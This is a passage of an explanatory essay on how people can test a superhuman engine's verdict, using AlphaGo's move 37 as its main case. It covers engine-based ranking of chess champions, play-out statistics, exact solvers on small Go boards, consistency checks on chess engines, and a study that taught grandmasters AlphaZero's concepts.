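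The calculation assumes that the player's mistakes are independent of the engine's, but that is in dispute. Suppose instead that, in the positions where the engine goes wrong, the weakest player makes the same mistake 80 per cent of the time and finds the best move the other 20 per cent. The two then share a mistake in 24 per cent of all positions and both find the best move in 64 per cent, so the weakest player agrees with the engine 88 per cent of the time and ranks first. Sharing two-fifths of the engine's mistakes would be enough to overtake the best player. This matters if a reviewer uses KataGo to compare AlphaGo's play with Lee's, because AlphaGo is much more likely than Lee to share KataGo's errors.

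Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis with stronger engines in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. With Shredder and two versions of Rybka, Capablanca still ranked first and Wilhelm Steinitz, the earliest champion, still ranked last in the groups they compared. This is good evidence that Capablanca's place was not specific to Crafty, though Guid and Bratko add that he tended to play simpler positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. The middle of the ranking was less stable. Crafty put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov, Rybka 3 reversed their order, and Bobby Fischer did much better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty.

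Evaluations of single positions varied more. Guid and Bratko tested ten chess programs, counting different versions separately, on a position from a 1914 Capablanca game. At a search depth of 12 plies, the evaluations ranged from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns, and those from two successive versions of Shredder differed by 0.35.

Their critics accepted that engines could be useful but wanted the assumption stated. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* argues that Crafty's ability to rank stronger players "needs to be justified". Haworth (2007), in *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!*, called an engine used this way a Reference Fallible Player. Later work used better engines. According to ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot graded 26,000 games played by champions with Stockfish, on the assumption that its moves were almost perfect.

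A stronger engine makes fewer errors like the one over Kasparov's bishop move, and averaging over thousands of moves reduces the effect of those that remain. Guid and Bratko's defence relies on this averaging, so it gives little support to an engine's verdict on a single famous move.

### Proofs and research proposals

Mathematics has an answer to this problem that Go mostly lacks. A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under a short list of fixed rules. It doesn't estimate whether the theorem is plausible, and it wasn't trained on examples. A mathematician can accept an AI system's proof without being able to follow it or trusting the system. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. The checker could also contain a bug, but its core is small enough for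 people to inspect, and other programmers can write a second checker from the same rules.

In Go, the rules provide this kind of check for finished games, and exact solvers extend it to some endgames. No solver can come close to proving that P10 kept a win for Black, because 324 points were still empty.

No proof checker or scoreboard can settle which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The only available answer key was the opinion of experienced researchers, who often disagreed. To get a usable key, Baig and colleagues had pairs of researchers discuss each proposal, kept only the opinions the researchers held with strong confidence, and discarded pairs of proposals with similar scores. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the key on 77 per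 cent of the remaining 92 pairs. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 60 per cent, plus or minus about 10 points.

A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used conference reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key for 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the conference. Those reviewers had a whole paper to read, but their scores are still human opinions.

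Such an answer key can show that a model's judgment matches the researchers', but not that it is better, because the model would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. Using only cases on which experts agree does not prevent this. In March 2016, a panel of Go professionals choosing between P10 and an ordinary move would probably have agreed confidently on the ordinary move.

Go players could eventually let the engines play and count the score. The nearest equivalent for two research proposals is to carry out both. That may take months, and researchers can still disagree about which result was worth more.

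## Tests that do not rest on the judge's word

A reviewer who doubts KataGo's estimate of move 37 can look for evidence that isn't another estimate. Engines can play the game out from that position, and the rules then determine the winner. On small enough boards, a solver can prove the answer. The reviewer can also check whether an engine contradicts itself, and people can read out some lines without an engine. All of these tests reduce how much the reviewer has to trust the judge engine, but each still relies on some assumptions.

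### Playing the position out

To compare P10 with G4, a reviewer sets up the position after each move, has engines play many games from each, and counts how often Black wins.

Counting wins in games played out from the position replaces a predicted win rate. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, dfan explains that AlphaGo Zero's network predicts the win rate from its training games, and that nobody plays out the particular position a thousand times. If the network overrates P10 and the engines detect the problem 50 moves later, the count will reveal it.

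Good moves differ so little that the count has to be very large. If Black's true win rates after the two moves are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of games needed for each move is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which means that if the moves were equally good, the test would still find a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which means the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. With win rates of 50 and 51 per cent, the bracket is about 0.5 and the denominator is 0.0001, which gives about 39,000 games per move.

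| Difference in win rate, near 50% | Games per move |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 385 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 157,000 |

Early in a game, one point of score is worth roughly 5 percentage points of win rate. Detecting a move that loses a whole point would therefore take about 1,600 games per move, and detecting a loss of 0.2 points would take 39,000. Comparing average margins instead of wins would require somewhat fewer games. If the final margins had a standard deviation of eight points (an invented figure), 25,000 games per move would be enough to detect a loss of 0.2 points.

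The computing time needed depends on how well the engines play. The 78,000 games for both moves are less than 2 per cent of the number in KataGo's 2019 training run. At that run's pace, they would take about eight and a half hours on up to 28 graphics processors, but the training games were played quickly. At 20 seconds per move, the speed KataGo had against Shin Jinseo, one machine would need almost nine years to play every game to move 211, where Lee resigned.

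The games also have to differ, because repeating the same game adds no evidence. The reviewer can vary them by adding some randomness to the choice of moves, though this slightly weakens play. Setting the komi so that the position is about even also helps, because a point changes the win rate most when the game is close.

A play-out match measures how well a move works for the engines that play it, which can differ from its value under perfect play. If White has a refutation of P10 that neither engine finds, Black will keep winning after P10, and more games will only narrow the margin of error around a wrong estimate. KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups survived its self-play in this way. Using a different engine as the opponent reduces this risk, and training an opponent specifically to beat the move would reduce it further.

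Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) describes a long series of matches of this kind. The website studies a single full-board problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection. Its author, Thomas Redecker, trained one KataGo network on the problem, and Karl Defontaines trained another using a quite different approach. Both networks found the same main line and the same result, a two-point win for White. Redecker then had them play 16-game matches from chosen positions, with each match covering both colours, four time limits and two search settings. Defontaines's network could punish mistakes that Redecker's had not detected in its own play.

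Sixteen games give little evidence of small differences, since the standard error of a win rate is then 12.5 percentage points. Redecker therefore repeats the matches as his network develops and also tracks its results in self-play. Igo Hatsuyôron 120 calls one variation a viable solution because Black's success rate in self-play settled between 45 and 55 per cent. That range is precise enough to judge whether a line works at all, but too wide to rank P10 and G4.

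Wu had earlier trained KataGo specifically on the same problem. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, the engine played itself from positions in the problem, at a komi it rated as even, and Wu gave it no information about which moves people believed were best. A reviewer could prepare an engine for the position at move 37 in the same way before the match. Nobody seems to have published a play-out test of move 37, with or without such training.

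### Exact solutions on small boards

An exact solver's results do not depend on anyone's playing strength. To prove that Black wins, it has to find one winning move for Black at every turn and deal with every legal reply by White. The weakest kind of solution establishes only who wins from the starting position. A stronger kind also provides a way of playing that secures the result, and the strongest covers every legal position. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (2009), van der Werf and Winands gave solutions of the second kind for most boards of up to 30 points. They also found several errors in solutions that human experts had published.

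The largest boards anyone has solved so far have 30 points. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) showed that Black wins by four on the 5×6 board. Their solver, Sanko, established this by proving that Black wins with a komi of 3.5 and White wins with 4.5. The two proofs took about 19 hours on a machine running 192 threads. On 5×5, where Black takes the whole board, Sanko took about a minute and a half.

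Sanko includes a small learned model that estimates who is winning, but the estimate only determines which lines the solver searches first. A bad estimate slows the proof but doesn't change the answer. KataGo's final evaluation, by contrast, consists of its network's estimates.

The answer depends on the exact rules. Under the basic ko rule and the conventions that van der Werf and Winands used, Black captures everything on the 4×7 board and wins by 28. Kharma and Schintke used positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and found that Black wins by only 12. In the critical line, White survives because superko forbids Black from retaking a stone.

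A reader also has to trust the program. Sanko doesn't produce a proof that a separate checker could verify, so anyone who doubts a result has to run the solver again. Kharma and Schintke published the solver so that people could do this. Its results matched those of slower methods in all of the roughly 78,000 comparisons.

The work of solving a board grows roughly tenfold for every two or three points added. Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6×6 would take at least 50 days on their machine. At that rate, the 13 extra points of a 7×7 board would raise the time to between 3,000 and 430,000 years. Even at the slower rate, going from 36 empty points to the 324 left after move 37 multiplies the work by 10 to the power of 96. Solvers can handle late endgames, as they do in Husna and Müller's puzzles, but no method of this kind can solve a full-board middlegame.

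### The 7×7 board

The 7×7 board shows how close an engine can get to a solution without a proof. KataGo's developers publish opening books for small boards, which are large trees of analysed positions. On 7×7, they believe Black wins by nine points under Chinese-style scoring and by eight under Japanese rules. As the book grew fiftyfold, its evaluations of the main lines in the first five to seven moves hardly changed.

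They don't call this a solution. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, described a formal proof as "vastly beyond reach", though he thought the two values were decent guesses. (Some researchers are trying to solve a different game on the same board, 7×7 Killall-Go, in which White wins by making one safe group. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) reports that many experts expect White to win it.)

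A stable answer can still be wrong. For decades, human analysts agreed that Black won by nine on the 7x7 board under Japanese rules as well. In 2020, with KataGo's help, players noticed a probing cut for White that saves a point. The earlier answer had remained stable because everyone had overlooked that move. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) adds that a research team had come across the critical moves in 2011 but had not connected them.

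On the 5×6 board, KataGo's book and the exact proof agree on a value of four. This is encouraging, but people had known the answer since 2009, so it wasn't a blind test. On larger boards the book has been less stable. While building the 8×8 book, the developers found that a line KataGo had rated as a draw after millions of visits was a loss. *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!* reports that deeper analysis gave a less favorable evaluation of a first move on the 3-4 point, which KataGo had previously rated as likely to be optimal.

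*KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that some evaluations in the 9×9 book flipped from winning to losing, all of them fairly deep in the tree, but that no major opening line was overturned. If evaluations on an 81-point board still reverse after years of work, the results of an ordinary search of four closely matched moves on a 361-point board can't be treated as final.

### Checking whether an engine contradicts itself

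A reviewer may know that two positions have the same value without knowing what that value is. If the engine gives them different values, at least one of those values is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to find mistakes in chess engines that no human could outplay.

They tested Leela Chess Zero with four checks. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Swapping White's and Black's positions, along with whose turn it is, doesn't change the value for the player to move. When a player has only one legal move, making that move can't change the value. Playing the engine's recommended move shouldn't change it much either. The engine's scale runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The table shows how often two values that should have matched differed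 by more than each threshold.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force mate.

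These figures come from searches of 400 positions each. When Fluri and colleagues searched eight times as many, failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also had a program breed positions to make the contradictions as large as possible, and this found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. Bad cases can therefore be easy to find by searching for them even when the average failure rate is low.

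Later work on another engine, Stockfish, is more favourable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that contradictions researchers had found in Stockfish with a shallow search of ten plies reappeared under the original conditions. With deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish was much more consistent, and for each position the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth.

Go suits these checks better than chess because stones have no direction, so every position has eight equivalent orientations. A reviewer could evaluate P10 and G4 in all eight. If P10 were 0.2 points worse on average, but its estimate varied by half a point between orientations, the evaluations would not clearly favor either move. Leela Zero's priors swing from one run to the next, which suggests that orientation can matter a good deal before the search corrects for it.

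The check on recommended moves also applies to old games. AlphaGo's estimate in game 4 fell sharply at move 87, although AlphaGo had been playing its own preferred moves. A win rate drifts towards 0 or 100 per cent as a game goes on, so a small change is not evidence of a mistake, but a sharp fall suggests an earlier misjudgment. Move 37 passes an informal version of this check because the evaluations Wu reports stay level when Black plays it.

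The remaining check is to search for longer and see whether the answer holds. The extra visits may just go to lines the engine already favours, so KataGo's developers use a stricter procedure for their books. They let the engine find its preferred move, then forbid that move and make it search the others. This forces the engine to examine replies it would otherwise barely visit, and the developers found the procedure very effective at correcting blind spots. After P10, a reviewer could forbid Lee's reply at P11, then the engine's next choice, and so on, to see whether White has a better move that an ordinary search barely examines.

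An engine could pass all of these checks and still be wrong. If a program rated every position at 50 per cent, its ratings would always be consistent. More realistically, an engine that overvalues central stones will overvalue them in all eight orientations of the board.

Making a system more consistent in one respect may not help in others. Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasting, and instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. The share of question pairs with clearly contradictory answers fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the share of questions where rewording substantially changed the forecast rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

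### What people can check for themselves

Readers can check an engine's evaluation themselves when the moves are forcing, as they mostly are after L10 in game 4. There are only a few replies to consider at each step, so a patient amateur can follow the analysis and look for mistakes. They can do this without trusting the engine, as long as they are confident that the analysis hasn't left out a good reply.

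This can work even for very long sequences. The Hatsuyôron problem involves a huge capturing race, and its human analysts have improved on the line that KataGo preferred in 2019. *KataGo's Bad-Shape Move in the Left Centre* (Igo Hatsuyôron 120, 2022) gives their accounting, and anyone can recount the liberties. In one variation, Black gains three points by capturing a stone but ends up one liberty worse off in the race, which loses a point and leaves a net gain of two. Joachim Meinhard found a move that preserved a liberty for Black, and Sergei Danilov found one that gained a point for White.

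The supposed benefit of P10 is influence over an empty centre, so there is nothing comparable to count. A professional can say whether the resulting shapes look attractive, but that opinion is also an estimate.

When two engines disagree about a quiet position, playing it out between them may lead to something people can check. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* suggests this method for two versions of the book. The version that rates Black's chances higher chooses Black's moves, the other chooses White's, and the reader plays on until they reach the tactic that caused the disagreement. A reviewer could do the same with KataGo and Leela Zero after P10. The game might end in a capture or a failed invasion that a person can judge, but it might also come down to half a point in the endgame.

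### Learning the engine's ideas

A more ambitious approach is to teach people the engine's concepts so they can better judge its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this in chess with four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title. They present move 37 as a leading example of knowledge that only machines had, but did not test it.

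The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines it chose from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and tried to teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed concepts that fitted human games at least as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

Each grandmaster solved chess puzzles built around three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the puzzles, and then tried new ones on the same concepts.

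| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

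The scoring matters more than the sample size for judging an engine. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study shows that grandmasters can learn to predict AlphaZero better, and a player who rightly rejected one of its moves would have lost a mark. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The researchers suggest that they were overthinking or falling back on familiar strategies, but some may just have disagreed with the move.

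Still, one of the examples shows how an explanation can make a verdict easier to check. AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, where a pawn could chase it away, while the grandmaster chose to move it directly to e3. In AlphaZero's analysis, Black's pawn advances to h6, the bishop retreats to e3 anyway, and White can later sacrifice the queen. White then stands better because the pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. This explanation replaces a vague preference for one bishop move with a specific claim about the pawn, which a strong player can check by analysing the line.

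Explanations of move 37 have not reached that point. The properties that Press and Golubev found may not be what KataGo's evaluation depends on. Fan Hui's explanation, that P10 works with Black's stones along the bottom, is closer to being testable. A reviewer could remove or move the stone at K4 and see whether KataGo still rates P10 as highly compared with the alternatives. That would test whether Fan's explanation accounts for KataGo's preference, but the reviewer would still be relying on KataGo to judge whether the preference is correct.
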